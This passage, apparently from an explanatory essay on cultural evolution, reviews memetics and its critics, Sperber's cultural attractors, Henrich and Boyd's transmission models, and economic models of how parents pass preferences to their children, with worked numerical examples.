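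If people gave up the rumour only when a disbeliever persuaded them to, the loss would be γ*i*(1 − *i*) instead of γ*i*. A rumour with β greater than γ would then spread to everyone, as the new words do in the replicator equation. How far a belief spreads therefore depends heavily on whether people can abandon it on their own.

The epidemic model also makes the idea of a memeplex more exact. Suppose someone who believes only in God persuades an average of 0.9 other people before losing the belief, someone who believes only in hell persuades 0.8, and someone who believes in both persuades 1.2 people to accept both. Each belief would die out alone, but the two would spread together. These numbers are invented, and memeticists would need to measure real ones to show that the parts of a religion help each other spread.

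In both models, each person who holds a variant passes it on independently of the other holders. To include conformist learners, a modeller would have to let the copying rates change with how common the variant is.

### Whether culture comes in units

To use these models, researchers must first decide what counts as one variant. Dawkins asked how many memes there are in a symphony, and whether the unit is the movement, the phrase, the bar or the chord. He answered as he had for genes, which he defined as stretches of chromosome copied accurately enough for selection to act on them. A phrase of Beethoven's Ninth is one meme if people copy it apart from the rest, as a European broadcaster did when it used one as a call-sign. Likewise, if almost everybody who accepts one part of Darwin's theory also accepts another, we can treat the two parts as a single meme. The size of a meme depends on what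 people copy together. This definition works well for music but is harder to apply to ideas, because two people may use the same words for a theory and understand it differently.

Memeticists also disagreed about what memes are made of. Chvaja describes how Juan Delius took them to be information stored in the connections between neurons, while Robert Aunger took them to be neurons' propensities to fire. William Benzon and Derek Gatherer placed them outside the head, in objects such as pots and songs. Gatherer favoured this view partly because researchers can count such things. But a potter who copies a pot has to work out how to make it, and much of that knowledge is not in the pot. In *The Meme Machine* (1999), Blackmore declined to choose among these views and defined a meme as anything that people pass on by imitation. She noted that Darwin had formulated natural selection without knowing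 about genes. However, Darwin could tell one organism from another, which is harder to do with memes.

Dennett's later definition is looser still. In 2017 he counted words as memes, along with ways of making arrows, cooking and dancing. A way of making arrows can exist in the maker's memory, in a demonstration and to some extent in the arrow, so Dennett doesn't have to pick one location. Two people can share it even if their brains store it differently. A preference could count as a meme in this sense, as a way of choosing. But ways of doing things have no natural boundaries either. Whether two arrow makers who hold the shaft differently use the same method depends on how finely we describe what they do. A meme defined this loosely is hard to distinguish from what dual inheritance theorists call a cultural variant.

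Evolution does not require discrete units in any case. Imagine three hunters with arrows of 60, 70 and 80 cm, whom one, two and three learners copy respectively. The hunters' arrows average 70 cm and the learners' arrows average 73.3 cm. If every learner cuts the arrow 1 cm too short, the new average is 72.3 cm. George Price's equation covers all such cases:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

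Here *z* is arrow length, *w* is the number of learners who copy a hunter, and Δ*z* is the difference between a hunter's arrow and his learners' arrows. The first term, 3.3 cm in this example, is the change due to hunters with longer arrows having more imitators. The second, −1 cm, is the change that learners introduce while copying. The population evolves even though length varies continuously and no learner makes an exact copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats replicators as a special case within a much broader family of evolutionary explanations, and notes that few researchers other than memeticists believe replicators are widespread in culture.

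### Whether a belief has a parent

Each copy of a gene descends from one earlier copy, but a belief often has several sources, as Wimsatt pointed out about faith in God. Dawkins defined the meme of Darwin's theory as whatever is common to all the brains that understand it, but the fact that people share an idea does not show that they copied it. They may agree because they learned from each other, looked at the same evidence, or, as the anthropologist Dan Sperber argues, reconstruct ideas in similar ways. The memeticist Aaron Lynch accepted that origin matters. Two people may have the same memory that an earthquake happened, but in Chvaja's account of Lynch's view, the memory is a meme in the person who learned of it from the news and not in the person who felt it.

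Edmonds (2002), in *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics*, explains why long lineages are necessary. He might tell a friend that the 192 bus goes from Stockport to central Manchester, but this is unlikely to pass through a long chain of people, because anyone who needs to be sure will check the timetable. The information is popular because it is true and useful, and the chain is too short for selection to improve it. Nursery rhymes are a better candidate. Children learn them by rote, rhyme and metre help preserve the wording, and printed versions go back hundreds of years. Edmonds also suggests legal phrases, which lawyers copy exactly so that a court has no chance to reinterpret them.

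A shared mistake is particularly good evidence of descent. Burns did not write "the sake of" in "Auld Lang Syne", so most people who sing it probably learned it from others who did, although a few may have made the slip independently. Some parts of culture therefore seem to have the lineages that memetics requires. Preferences seem less likely to have them. A taste for chilli usually develops over many meals with many people, which makes it more like religious faith than a nursery rhyme.

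### Whether fitness explains anything

Dawkins proposed measuring a meme's survival value by citations or shoe sales, which invites the objection that the explanation is circular. If a meme's fitness is the number of copies people make, then saying it spread because it was fit means only that it spread because it spread. Critics have made the same complaint about natural selection, and biologists answer it by saying in advance which features should help. For example, a moth that matches the bark of local trees should survive better where birds hunt by sight, and researchers can check whether it does.

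Memeticists can do the same. Dawkins proposed that a few people start singing "God saves our gracious Queen" to see whether the extra hissing "s" spreads. A more careful experiment would also introduce altered words without a hiss, since people might copy any change they noticed. His explanation of why the idea of hell spread is much weaker. He attributes its success to its psychological impact but gives no way to measure that impact separately from that success, and plenty of frightening ideas have never caught on.

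Edmonds asked for evidence that, over a long period, a meme's success correlates with identifiable advantages. Memeticists also have to rule out cultural drift, which can spread a variant with no advantage. Fitness can therefore explain why a meme spread if researchers measure its advantage separately from its spread. Memetic explanations of religion have seldom met this condition.

### Why memetics did not become an established science

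Edmonds was an editor of the *Journal of Memetics* and called himself a "memetic agnostic". In 2002 he warned that memetics would become a footnote in the history of science unless memeticists produced three things. The first was a conclusive case study, with a physical copying mechanism, long unbroken lineages and numbers that agreed with Price's equation. The second was a testable theory of when it helps to treat an idea as a self-interested meme. The third was a simulation in which memes emerge among believable individuals without the programmer building imitation in.

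The journal published 41 original studies between its start in 1997 and 2005, when it closed because it was not receiving enough good submissions. In the last issue, Edmonds concluded that the close analogy between genes and memes had failed, but that evolutionary models of communication continued under other names. The blog post *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015) quotes his complaint that memeticists had tried to explain religion and consciousness before they had evidence or detailed causal models. He also held that describing something in terms of memes does not show that it has their properties.

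One piece of Edmonds's evidence was poor. He plotted how often papers in Google Scholar mentioned memetics and found a peak in 2001. Tyler, who defends memetics, repeated the search in 2008 and found that mentions had risen every year from 1990 to 2006. He concluded that Edmonds had mistaken a delay in indexing recent papers for a loss of interest. Tyler is probably right about the delay, but his count does not show that the field was producing results, because a paper that mentions memetics may be attacking it.

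Chvaja blames memetics' lack of success on how it started. Biologists had Mendel's experiments and a theory of natural selection well before they found the physical structure of genes. Memeticists began with the general idea of a replicator and looked for something in culture that fitted it, so they spent their effort trying to work out what memes are. Dual inheritance theorists began with models of when social learning would be an advantage, which gave psychologists and anthropologists predictions to test. Chvaja measures a theory's success by how many scientists accept and work with it, so his comparison may explain why researchers preferred dual inheritance theory, but it cannot show that memetics is false.

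In *Why is there still no science of memes?*, Blackmore replies that research on imitation was flourishing and that much of it supported memetic theory. But dual inheritance theorists also expect people to be good imitators, so this research does not favour memetics over its main rival. Chvaja reports that in 2019 Blackmore asked whether any testable prediction separates the two theories, and wrote that if they are the same, "I might as well give up on memetics!"

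### Online content and systems of linked traits

Copying online removes some of the difficulties. A repost is an exact copy with a single parent, and the platform can record which post it came from. Researchers can follow hundreds of millions of such copies, as Niitsuma, Yoshida and colleagues did on Twitter. But people may share a post to mock it, so reposts are a poor measure of what they believe or want. Users deliberately alter the joke images that most people now call memes. Limor Shifman, who studies internet culture, therefore treats an internet meme as a group of related items that people make with the other items in mind.

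The idea of the memeplex has also survived in recent work on how cultural traits depend on each other. In *The dynamics of cultural systems*, Jansson (2026) treats each part of a cultural system as something that may itself be a system, and researchers choose the level that suits their question instead of looking for a smallest unit. Ripped jeans can suggest poverty, punk rebellion or expensive fashion, depending on what else people wear and believe. Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left in left-hand-drive cars, which made it harder to see when overtaking. Jansson suggests this may partly explain why Sweden switched to driving on the right.

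Political preferences are linked in similar ways. Americans who believe that humans are changing the climate also tend to favour gun regulation, although neither view implies the other. Jansson suggests how climate policy may have become linked to the left. In the 1970s and 1980s even conservative leaders such as Margaret Thatcher voiced strong concern about the climate, but regulation and carbon pricing fitted left-wing programmes more easily. Once the parties had taken sides, the association may have sustained itself. If this conjecture is right, a preference for climate action does not have the fixed copying rate that the replicator equation requires. The same argument for a carbon tax may persuade a learner who identifies with the left and put off one who identifies with the right.

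## Whether cultural evolution needs faithful copying

Sperber thinks that in most cultural transmission, what learners take away depends on what they already believe, as it does when they hear an argument for a carbon tax. Learners see only what another person does or says, so they infer the belief or preference behind it and build their own version. A child whose aunt refuses a glass of wine has to guess whether the aunt dislikes the taste, has a religious objection or is about to drive home.

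In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), Sperber adds that even if one item leads to another very similar one, that does not establish memetic inheritance. A guest might enjoy a friend's lasagne and make one the following week. The friend's dish prompted the guest's, but the two may taste alike only because both cooks already knew how to make a white sauce.

Sperber also questioned whether selection could shape culture much at all. Natural selection can build complex adaptations because genes mutate so rarely that an advantage has time to spread. People change ideas almost every time they pass them on, so in his view something other than faithful copying must keep traditions stable.

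### Cultural attractors

Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, explain Sperber's answer with the story of Cinderella. People have told recognisably the same story for generations, although hardly anybody repeats it word for word. Each narrator changes some of the details, but most include the coach made from a pumpkin because it is so memorable. A cultural attractor is a form towards which people's reconstructions tend in this way, even when nobody copies exactly.

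Calling the pumpkin coach an attractor only means that versions of the story cluster around it. Sperber accepts this, and asks researchers to look for the causes of the clustering, which he calls factors of attraction. Unless researchers can identify such causes, the account is as circular as explaining a meme's spread by its fitness. Psychologists have some independent evidence of a cause in the pumpkin's case. In laboratory experiments, they found that people remember ideas better when those ideas violate a few ordinary expectations and fit the rest.

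Factors of attraction can be physical as well as psychological. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on cultural attraction gives the example of dry stone walls, which people build in similar ways all over the world. Every stone has a different shape, so a waller cannot simply repeat what a teacher did. The methods are still similar because gravity makes badly placed stones fall everywhere. Other factors are local, such as the type of stone. Granite and limestone call for different techniques, so attraction can also explain why two regions continue to differ.

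### Strong attractors and weak selection

In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) accepted Sperber's premises for the sake of argument and used three mathematical models to show that his conclusions did not follow. They pointed out that his criticism applies better to memetics than to their own tradition. Of the 38 models in Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book, 19 already dealt with continuously varying traits and allowed any amount of copying error.

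Their first model places beliefs about the moon on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone at 0 thinks the moon is a conscious being with goals and moods, and someone at 1 thinks it is a big rock. A person in between might believe that gravity moves the moon but that its colour shows its mood. Such mixed beliefs are hard to maintain, so learners who encounter one tend to infer something closer to an end of the scale.

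In their simulation the dividing line is at 0.6. A learner who observes somebody at *x* infers a value halfway between *x* and 0 if *x* is below the line, and halfway between *x* and 1 if it is above. A belief at 0.4 therefore becomes 0.2 in the next learner and then 0.1, while a belief at 0.7 becomes 0.85 and then 0.925. Learners also slightly prefer to learn from people with high values of *x*, perhaps because those people are more successful. The chance of being chosen is proportional to 1 + 0.05*x*, so somebody at 1 is 5% more likely to be chosen than somebody at 0.

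Attraction is much the stronger force, and within about five rounds nearly everybody is close to 0 or 1. After that it has almost nothing left to do, because someone who learns from a person at 0 also ends up at 0. Only the 5% advantage still changes the population. If *p* is the share of people near 1, then

*p*′ = 1.05*p* / (1 + 0.05*p*),

which is the replicator equation for two variants. If beliefs are spread evenly over the scale at the start, about 40% of people end up near 1, and it takes a little over 50 further rounds for the share to reach 90%. Henrich and Boyd's simulated populations of 200 people followed the equation closely, apart from some drift.

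The result counts against rejecting replicator models on the grounds that attractors are strong. Strong attractors sort continuous beliefs into a few distinct types, and the stronger they are, the better the replicator equation describes what happens next. This requires at least two attractors, because with only one, everyone would converge on it and there would be no variation for selection to act on.

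Henrich and Boyd apply the same model to people's ideas of what is fair. Young and Burke found that nearly all sharecropping contracts in Illinois gave the landowner either half or two thirds of the crop. Contracts varied little within a community, although land quality varied a lot. Henrich and Boyd suggest that the two ratios are attractors because simple ratios are easy to remember, and that farmers then copied whichever contract successful people used. This is a conjecture, since simple ratios are also easier to negotiate and check at harvest.

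### When attraction affects the outcome

Henrich and Boyd concluded from their model that selection alone determines where the population ends up. Claidière and Sperber (2007) replied in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution* that this conclusion depends on how the model treats attraction.

In the moon model, the belief that learners favour is itself an attractor. If people instead most admired a mixed belief at 0.7, learners who copied its holders would infer something closer to 1. The population would end up at 1, and hardly anybody would hold the 0.7 belief. If people most admired a belief at 0.4, the population would end up at 0. Selection here determines which attractor the population reaches, but it cannot take the population anywhere else.

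Henrich and Boyd also assumed that nobody crosses the dividing line. Claidière and Sperber treat attraction as probabilistic, so learners usually move towards the nearer attractor but sometimes away from it. Suppose that in each round 10% of learners who copy a person near 1 end up near 0, and 2% of those who copy a person near 0 end up near 1. The share near 1 then settles at 17% without selection, 23% with the 5% advantage, and 50% with a 20% advantage. If nobody crossed the line, even the 5% advantage would eventually bring the whole population to 1.

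Acerbi and Mesoudi find Claidière and Sperber's version more convincing, and it is hard to see why real learners would never cross the line. But the relative importance of the two forces then depends on how often learners cross it, which we can't learn from a model. Chance also matters, because a belief with a 5% advantage that starts with one person in a population of 200 would usually die out soon, although Acerbi and Mesoudi write that in the original model a single person on the favoured side is enough to convert everyone.

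### Correcting errors by following the majority

Henrich and Boyd's second model has two distinct variants and very poor copying. Learners misread what another person believes 20% of the time, whichever variant that person holds. If 90% of people hold a variant and each learner observes one of them, the share who adopt it is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

Errors of this size would erase a tradition within a few generations, as Sperber argued.

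Now suppose each learner observes five people and adopts whichever variant most of them seem to hold. The learner still has only a 74% chance of seeing the common variant in any one person, but needs to see it in just three of the five. The chance of that is

10(0.74)³(0.26)² + 5(0.74)⁴(0.26) + (0.74)⁵ = 0.274 + 0.390 + 0.222 = 0.886.

The variant's frequency falls only from 90% to 89%, then settles near 85%. This result depends heavily on how many people each learner observes, as the table shows.

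| Round | Learners copy one person | Learners follow the majority of three | Learners follow the majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 74% | 83% | 89% |
| 2 | 64% | 78% | 88% |
| 5 | 53% | 69% | 86% |
| 10 | 50% | 61% | 85% |
| Long run | 50% | 50% | 85% |

When each learner samples five people, a group in which only 15% hold the variant stays at 15%, so two groups can keep opposite customs even though every learner makes frequent mistakes. Henrich and Boyd used larger samples. With samples of ten people and the same error rate, a variant that everybody held would lose only about 2% of its holders in a round.

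The model shows that a population can preserve a variant that individuals copy badly, but it assumes that learners always follow the majority they perceive. If learners sometimes copied one of the five people at random instead, and misread others 20% of the time, they would have to follow the majority at least 76% of the time to keep the groups different. In the Zürich experiment by Efferson and colleagues, where learners also saw the choices of five people, those who conformed at all followed the majority 38% of the time. That would be enough if learners misread others only 10% of the time. So conformity can correct moderate errors, but if Sperber is right about how inaccurate transmission is, it would have to be considerably stronger than it was in Zürich or draw on many more people.

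### Blending and accumulated skill

Young hunters who average the lengths of other people's arrows copy none of them exactly. A learner who sees arrows of 16, 20 and 21 cm would make one of 19 cm. If longer arrows kill more game and the learner gives the two better hunters' arrows, the 20 and 21 cm ones, twice the weight of the other, the new arrow would be (16 + 2 × 20 + 2 × 21)/5 = 19.6 cm, which is closer to the lengths that work best.

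Blending does reduce variation. If every learner averages the arrow lengths of three people chosen at random, the variance in length falls to a third each round, and soon the arrows are too similar for learners to pick out better ones. Copying errors replace the lost variation, which selective learning needs. If they add a variance of *E* per round, the total variance *V* settles at 1.5*E*, the solution to *V* = *V*/3 + *E*.

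Henrich and Boyd's third model makes a similar point about skills. All *N* learners in a community try to copy its most skilled member. The typical learner falls short by α, and the results scatter around that level by an amount β, so a few learners do better than the expert through luck or a useful mistake. Average skill changes in each round by

Δ*z̄* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

With α = 5 and β = 1, only about one learner in 150 surpasses the expert. A community of 50 loses about 0.5 units of skill per round, while a community of 200 gains about 0.9, because it is more likely to include a learner who happens to surpass the expert and whom everyone can copy next. Skill holds steady at about 83 learners. Henrich used this model to argue that a fall in population caused the Tasmanians to lose complex technology over the last 8,000 years.

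The model requires that learners can rank people from better to worse and identify the best. They can do this for making arrows or canoes, but there is no obvious way to rank people by their taste in music or their views about what people owe their parents. Henrich and Boyd doubt that some religious beliefs accumulate improvements, because in their terms α is large and β is small. Their third model is therefore a much better answer to Sperber for techniques than for preferences.

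### Transmission chains

Psychologists can study reconstruction without selection by using transmission-chain experiments, in which one participant learns something from the experimenter, a second learns it from the first, a third from the second, and so on. Nettle explains in *What is cultural evolution like?* that selection cannot act on such a chain because everyone in it has exactly one cultural parent and one cultural child. The selection term in Price's equation is therefore zero, and any systematic change must come from what the participants do to the material.

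Acerbi and Mesoudi describe an experiment of this kind by Xu and colleagues. The first participant in each chain learned invented words that the researchers had paired at random with shades of colour. Each later participant learned from the pairings the previous one had produced, for 13 "generations" in all. The words gradually came to group the shades much as colour terms in real languages do, although nobody chose between rival vocabularies. This is good evidence that learners can create order without selection, but weaker evidence that the order comes from colour vision alone, because the participants already spoke a language with colour words.

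Mesoudi and Whiten had participants pass along descriptions of everyday events, such as a visit to a restaurant. The participants replaced details like opening the door and sitting down with the statement that the man had gone to a restaurant, which was not in the original description. They had evidently understood the event and described it in their own words.

Transmission chains exclude selection by design, so we cannot use them to measure how much it contributes elsewhere. Eriksson and Coultas tried to compare selection with retelling from memory, using urban legends. When participants retold the stories from memory, the disgusting parts survived better than the others. When participants could only choose which stories to read and pass on unaltered, they also favoured disgusting material, and by the end of the chains nothing mild was left. Some mild material survived in the retellings,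 so Acerbi and Mesoudi infer that selection had the larger effect. But rejecting a whole story is a different task from forgetting a detail, so the comparison is weak evidence about which process has the larger effect in ordinary conversation.

### How Darwinian culture is

Acerbi and Mesoudi argue that the two sides mostly differ in emphasis. Sperber and his colleagues sometimes count every directional change as attraction, even the effects of prestige and conformity. Acerbi and Mesoudi would reserve the word for changes people make while reconstructing something, which they consider identical to Boyd and Richerson's guided variation. The two are mathematically equivalent, though improving a recipe on purpose differs from misremembering a story.

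Whether copying counts as faithful also depends on how much detail we compare. Most people who retell Cinderella keep its plot but change its sentences. It depends on what is being copied too. One wrong step out of ten ruins a Windsor knot, so learners have to copy the whole sequence. The same people may also copy closely or loosely depending on whom they are watching. Flynn and Smith found that adults who watched an experimenter open a puzzle box copied even the pointless steps, including when the box was transparent and they could see that those steps did nothing. When the demonstrator was another participant, they left out the pointless steps if the box was transparent.

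The psychologist Liane Gabora rejects the Darwinian framework more thoroughly. In *Five clarifications about cultural evolution* (2013), she argues that each idea is distributed across many neurons that respond to tiny features, so ideas are neither discrete nor continuous. She argues that this distribution is how people make new associations. She also points out that cells interpret genes to build a body but copy the same genes without interpretation for the next generation, so offspring do not generally inherit changes to a parent's body. Culture has no such separation, since people pass on ideas that they have already altered.

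Her second argument is a reason not to call cultural change natural selection, but it doesn't undermine the models of Henrich and Boyd, because Price's equation has a term for such alterations. Her point about associations is harder to accommodate. Henrich and Boyd say they could describe a belief about the moon with several numbers instead of one and get the same results. But the modeller would still have to decide in advance what the numbers measure, so the model could not represent a person who connects the moon with something nobody had thought of.

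Nettle, who has published Darwinian work on culture himself, raises a more practical doubt. The cell's machinery copies a useless stretch of DNA as readily as a vital one, so biologists can apply one theory to eyes, blood proteins and foraging without knowing how the genes involved work. But people care about what they copy. For example, common words tend to be short. Speakers may have adopted the shorter of the forms they heard, which would be selection, or they may have shortened words they used often, which would be transformation. Nettle thinks cultural traits differ too much in such respects for a single theory to do for culture what natural selection does for biology.

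Researchers can still use evolutionary models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber arrange these models in a nested series. The broadest only track how common each type is over time. A narrower group explains each distribution by the one just before it, a still narrower group also requires selection, and the narrowest also requires replicators. Dual inheritance theory can drop the requirement for replicators entirely and much of the requirement for selection, but memetics cannot.

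### Stable preferences without exact copies

Claidière and Sperber give smoking as an example of selection and attraction acting in turn. A beginner may copy a friend who smokes a few cigarettes a day, then move towards either none or about 25 a day. If most smokers behave like this, the number of heavy smokers can stay much the same for years even though few of them copied a heavy smoker. The friend's example affects who starts, while something else, presumably nicotine, determines how much they want to smoke. Acerbi's *Cultural evolution and cultural attraction* reports more general models in which stable traditions arise with neither copying nor selection.

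A whole population's preference can also change through reconstruction. The anthropologist Olivier Morin found that portraits in which the sitter looks straight at the viewer became more common over time, and suggests that people innately tend to look at such faces. Each new generation of painters preferred the direct gaze more than its teachers had, while individual painters did not change their style as they aged. The apprentices may have altered what they learned, or they may have copied the most popular paintings of their day, and the data cannot show which.

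People's existing values can act as attractors. Adamic and colleagues studied short texts that Facebook users copied and pasted by hand, and found that 11% of copies contained changes. One text said that nobody should die because they couldn't afford health insurance. Some conservatives kept the form of the sentence but replaced the preference it expressed with their own, writing that nobody should die because the government was involved in health care.

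Two equally stable preferences may therefore respond very differently to a temporary change. In the model with five people, a campaign that cut a custom from 85% to 40% would have a lasting effect, because learners would then follow the new majority and the custom would keep falling to 15%. A campaign that made heavy smokers cut down for a month would probably have no lasting effect, because they would still be addicted when it ended.

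## How preferences pass from parents, peers and institutions

Heavy smokers relapse after a campaign because nicotine has made cigarettes rewarding to them. Other people can also change what a person finds rewarding. In *Cultural Incentive Learning*, Rigoli and Lennon (2025) distinguish learning the transition function, or what leads to what, from learning the reward function, or how desirable each outcome is. Someone who learns that opening the fridge will probably produce a chocolate bar has learned part of the transition function. A girl whose brother shows her where the chocolate is learns how to get something she already wanted, but if she comes to like coffee because he drinks it, she wants something new.

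People may keep pursuing an end long after the conditions that gave rise to it have gone, whereas they drop a means once it stops working.

### Learning what to want

Rigoli and Lennon describe an experiment in which rats saw a visual signal just before they received sugar water. The researchers then gave the rats sugar together with lithium chloride, which makes them sick, so that they no longer wanted the sugar. The rats still pressed a lever repeatedly to make the signal appear, although no sugar followed. They can't have wanted the signal as a means to sugar, so it must have become rewarding in itself, which psychologists call conditioned reinforcement.

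Humans may come to value a signal just by watching others receive a reward after it. In a study of children, one group saw a signal and then received a reward, a second group watched this happen to other children, and a third saw neither the signal nor the reward. The first two groups both later did more than the third to make the signal appear, even when no reward came with it. This is weaker evidence than the rat experiment, because the children may have hoped that the reward would follow.

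Children also seem to adopt goals from each other. Researchers gave three- to five-year-olds a plastic disc for each correct answer, but this did not improve their performance. The children then watched other children receive discs, but could not see what they did to earn them. After that, the discs did improve their performance. Rigoli and Lennon conclude that the children inferred that their peers wanted discs and adopted the goal. The children may instead have concluded that discs were useful for something else, such as gaining an adult's approval, in which case they had learned a means to a goal rather than a new goal.

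The same doubt applies to much of the evidence on prestige. Someone who copies a celebrity's haircut may have come to like it, or may only want to be admired. Rigoli and Lennon say nobody yet knows when copying prestigious people changes what the copiers want for its own sake.

Institutions can create new ends by deciding which behaviour brings rewards and punishments. Rigoli and Lennon's main example is the medieval French serf, whose lord ran the local court. A serf who was punished for disobedience, or who heard of others being punished, might come to value obedience itself. He would then have internalised the norm, meaning he would follow it even if nobody could punish him. Serfs probably imitated other serfs more than they imitated nobles, because nobles seemed too different to copy when people believed that birth fixed a person's rank.

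To tell an internalised norm from fear, we would need something like the lithium chloride test, in which obedience continues after the punishment disappears. The Black Death came close to providing one. It killed about a third of Europe's population, which made the surviving peasants' labour scarcer and strengthened their position against their landlords. Many revolted in the following decades. Rigoli and Lennon take this as a case of peasants acquiring a desire for freedom, but the peasants may have already wanted freedom and only then had a chance of getting it. The revolts suggest that many of them had not internalised obedience very deeply.

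Rigoli and Lennon also propose that the two kinds of learning have opposite effects when a society changes. New conditions bring new rewards and punishments, which teach some people new preferences. Most of the people available to imitate still hold the old ones, so imitation slows the change. It could also preserve a taboo after the danger behind it has passed, particularly if the taboo is easy to follow. They suggest something similar happened in early industrial England, where a few employers embraced innovation while most kept to the values of the guilds. They call this speculation, and it would be hard to test, because employers who did well under the old rules also had a financial reason to defend them.

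### Parents who want children like themselves

Besides setting an example, parents choose schools, friends and places of worship partly to influence what their children will want. *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) models how these efforts change a population's preferences.

Suppose everybody holds one of two preferences, *a* or *b*, and a share *q* of people hold *a*. Each parent has one child, who is born with neither preference. A parent who holds *a* passes it on directly with probability *d*ₐ. If that fails, the child takes the preference of a role model picked at random from the whole population, perhaps a teacher or a friend, and the role model holds *a* with probability *q*. The probabilities for the child of an *a* parent are therefore

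P(*a* → *a*) = *d*ₐ + (1 − *d*ₐ)*q*

P(*a* → *b*) = (1 − *d*ₐ)(1 − *q*).

For the child of a *b* parent they are

P(*b* → *b*) = *d*ᵦ + (1 − *d*ᵦ)(1 − *q*)

P(*b* → *a*) = (1 − *d*ᵦ)*q*.

The share of the next generation that holds *a* is *q*P(*a* → *a*) + (1 − *q*)P(*b* → *a*), which simplifies to

*q*′ = *q* + *q*(1 − *q*)(*d*ₐ − *d*ᵦ).

Bisin and Verdier use the continuous version, d*q*/d*t* = *q*(1 − *q*)(*d*ₐ − *d*ᵦ). This has the same form as the equation for a content bias, but replaces the variant's attractiveness with the difference between the two groups' success at passing their preferences to their children. If *d*ₐ and *d*ᵦ are constant, as they were in Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's model, the preference that parents pass on more successfully eventually takes over.

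Bisin and Verdier let parents decide how hard to try. They assume that parents care about their children but judge their children's lives by their own preferences, a habit they call imperfect empathy. Write *u*ₐ(*x*) for how good an *a* parent thinks a choice *x* is, and let *x*ₐ and *x*ᵦ be the choices that people with each preference make. A perfectly empathetic *a* parent with a *b* child would ask how satisfied the child is, *u*ᵦ(*x*ᵦ). A parent with imperfect empathy asks how good the child's choice looks to the parent, *u*ₐ(*x*ᵦ). Since *x*ₐ is the choice the parent likes best, the parent gains

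*V*ₐ = *u*ₐ(*x*ₐ) − *u*ₐ(*x*ᵦ)

if the child shares the parent's preference. Bisin and Verdier call this quantity cultural intolerance. Their later survey, *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization* (Bisin and Verdier, 2010), gives the example of religious parents who want their children to succeed but would regret it if the children had to adopt secular norms to do so.

The survey also works out the simplest case, in which passing on a preference with probability *d* has a cost of *d*²/2 in time, money and attention. Raising *d*ₐ slightly makes a difference only if the child would otherwise have picked up *b*, which has a probability of 1 − *q*. The benefit of a little more effort is therefore *V*ₐ(1 − *q*) and its cost is *d*ₐ, so parents choose

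*d*ₐ = *V*ₐ(1 − *q*) and *d*ᵦ = *V*ᵦ*q*.

Parents try harder to pass on a preference when few other people share it, and hardly try when nearly everybody does, because their children will learn it from the rest of society. Bisin and Verdier call this cultural substitution.

### Why both preferences persist

Let *V*ₐ = 0.6 and *V*ᵦ = 0.4. Then *d*ₐ − *d*ᵦ = 0.6(1 − *q*) − 0.4*q* = 0.6 − *q*, so *q*, the share that holds *a*, rises when it is below 60% and falls when it is above 60%.

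| Generation | *a* starts as a minority | *a* starts as a large majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 95% |
| 5 | 39% | 83% |
| 10 | 55% | 69% |
| 20 | 60% | 61% |

In general, *a* settles at *V*ₐ/(*V*ₐ + *V*ᵦ), whatever its starting value. The more intolerant group ends up larger but does not eliminate the other.

Individual families keep changing even after the shares have settled. When 60% of parents hold *a*, parents of either kind pass on their preference directly with probability 0.24. About 30% of *a* parents' children and 46% of *b* parents' children end up with the other preference. In a population of 100 families, about 18 children switch each way, so the shares stay the same.

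The balance can also persist when *a* and *b* parents have different numbers of children. If *a* parents had only half as many children as *b* parents, 0.6(1 − *q*) would count for half as much, and *a* would settle at 43% instead of 60%. If parents' efforts were fixed and equal, a preference that halved the number of children would disappear. Parents' adjustment of their efforts is therefore another way for culture to maintain a preference that natural selection would be expected to remove. Unlike Dawkins's celibate priests, these parents need no more influence over other people's children than an ordinary role model has.

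Parents can also influence whom their children meet. In another version of the model, the child has to accept the parent's preference and also meet somebody who shares it in a restricted circle, such as a school. If the child accepts preference *a* with probability 0.6 and 50% of the circle holds *a*, the parent succeeds directly with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Parents choose both the probability of acceptance and the share of the circle that holds their preference, and those in a minority have more reason to pay for separate schools or to live close together. Both preferences persist in this version too.

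Bisin and Verdier connect the model with groups such as Basques, Quebecois and Orthodox Jews, who have kept languages or religions that many observers expected to disappear. But minorities that lasted are easier to notice, and many others have lost their languages and religions. That cannot happen in the basic model, where a rare preference always recovers. The model may miss these losses because it leaves out chance events, which can wipe out a small group, and because it assumes that parents in a tiny minority can still pass on their preference if they try hard enough.

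The 2001 paper also argues that the parents' efforts are wasteful. At the settled shares, the two groups' efforts cancel out, so if everybody stopped, the shares would stay the same and nobody would bear the cost. Parents who cared only about the make-up of society would then be better off, but the parents in the model care about their own child. If all *a* parents stopped, each would save 0.24²/2 = 0.029 but lose 0.058, because the chance of having an *a* child would fall from about 70% to 60%. By the same calculation, *b* parents would also be worse off.

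### When family and society reinforce each other

Cultural substitution depends on parents being able to succeed without help. Bisin and Verdier's alternative takes its name from the saying that it takes a village to raise a child. The child meets the parent and a random role model together, and the parent's effort can succeed only if the two agree. An *a* parent who makes an effort *e* then succeeds directly with probability *d*ₐ = *eq*. With the same kind of cost, *e*²/2, the best effort is *V*ₐ*q*(1 − *q*), so

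*d*ₐ = *V*ₐ*q*²(1 − *q*).

Success now rises with the share of the population that holds preference *a*, until that share reaches two thirds. Parents in a small minority can achieve little at home because their child seldom sees anyone else who agrees with them.

The two preferences can still balance at *q* = *V*ᵦ/(*V*ₐ + *V*ᵦ), but this balance is unstable. With *V*ₐ = 0.6 and *V*ᵦ = 0.4, the balance point is 40%, so *a* eventually takes over if it starts above that share and disappears if it starts below. Greater intolerance helps a preference in both versions of the model, but in this one it only lowers the starting share the preference needs to take over. The process is slow, since *a* would gain less than one percentage point in the first generation if it started at 50%.

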